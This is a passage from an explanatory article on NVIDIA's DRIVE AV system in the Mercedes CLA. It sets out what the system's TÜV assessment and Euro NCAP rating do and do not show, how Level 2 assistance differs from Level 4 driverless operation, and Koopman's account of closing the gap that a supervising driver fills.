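- TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and NVIDIA completed the assessment successfully.
- The consumer safety programme Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025, out of 49 models.

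A certified operating system can run a driving program that makes bad decisions. Euro NCAP's tests cover crash protection and functions such as emergency braking and lane keeping, but not unsupervised driving. The UN assessment is the most relevant because it concerns DRIVE AV itself, but Kani does not report whether the assessors examined the choice between the two stacks. NVIDIA calls the classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified" on its product page but does not name the certificate. Even a full certificate for that stack would not show that the car switches to it in time.

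### Assisting a driver and replacing one

According to Constellation Research, Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius called the CLA's driver-assistance system "a very sophisticated level two system". At Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the car must reach a safe state without help, within the conditions it was designed for. NVIDIA markets DRIVE AV for everything from "Level 2++", which is not an official level, to Level 4. It also calls the new Mercedes S-Class's architecture "L4-ready", which describes the design and does not mean the car has been approved for Level 4.

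Approval of a Level 2 product is little evidence that its safeguard could support a driverless car, because the driver is a further backup controller who can compensate for a missed obstacle or a late switch. Regulators treat the two cases separately. UN Regulation No. 171, for example, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, so a car on sale there has not necessarily passed a government review of its driving software.

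There appears to be no public case of an authority certifying a learned driver for driverless use on the basis of a Simplex switch or shield. Auto GCAS is the nearest operational precedent, but it guards a human pilot.

In 2017, Koopman described how a car might progress from approval with a supervising driver to approval without one. Engineers define some conditions in which they can show that the car is safe and others in which it must take failsafe action. A human has to supervise in the gap between them, where the software cannot determine whether the car is safe. A Level 2 car can drive in that gap every day, but to remove the driver, engineers have to close it by proving more situations safe or having the car stop in more of them.
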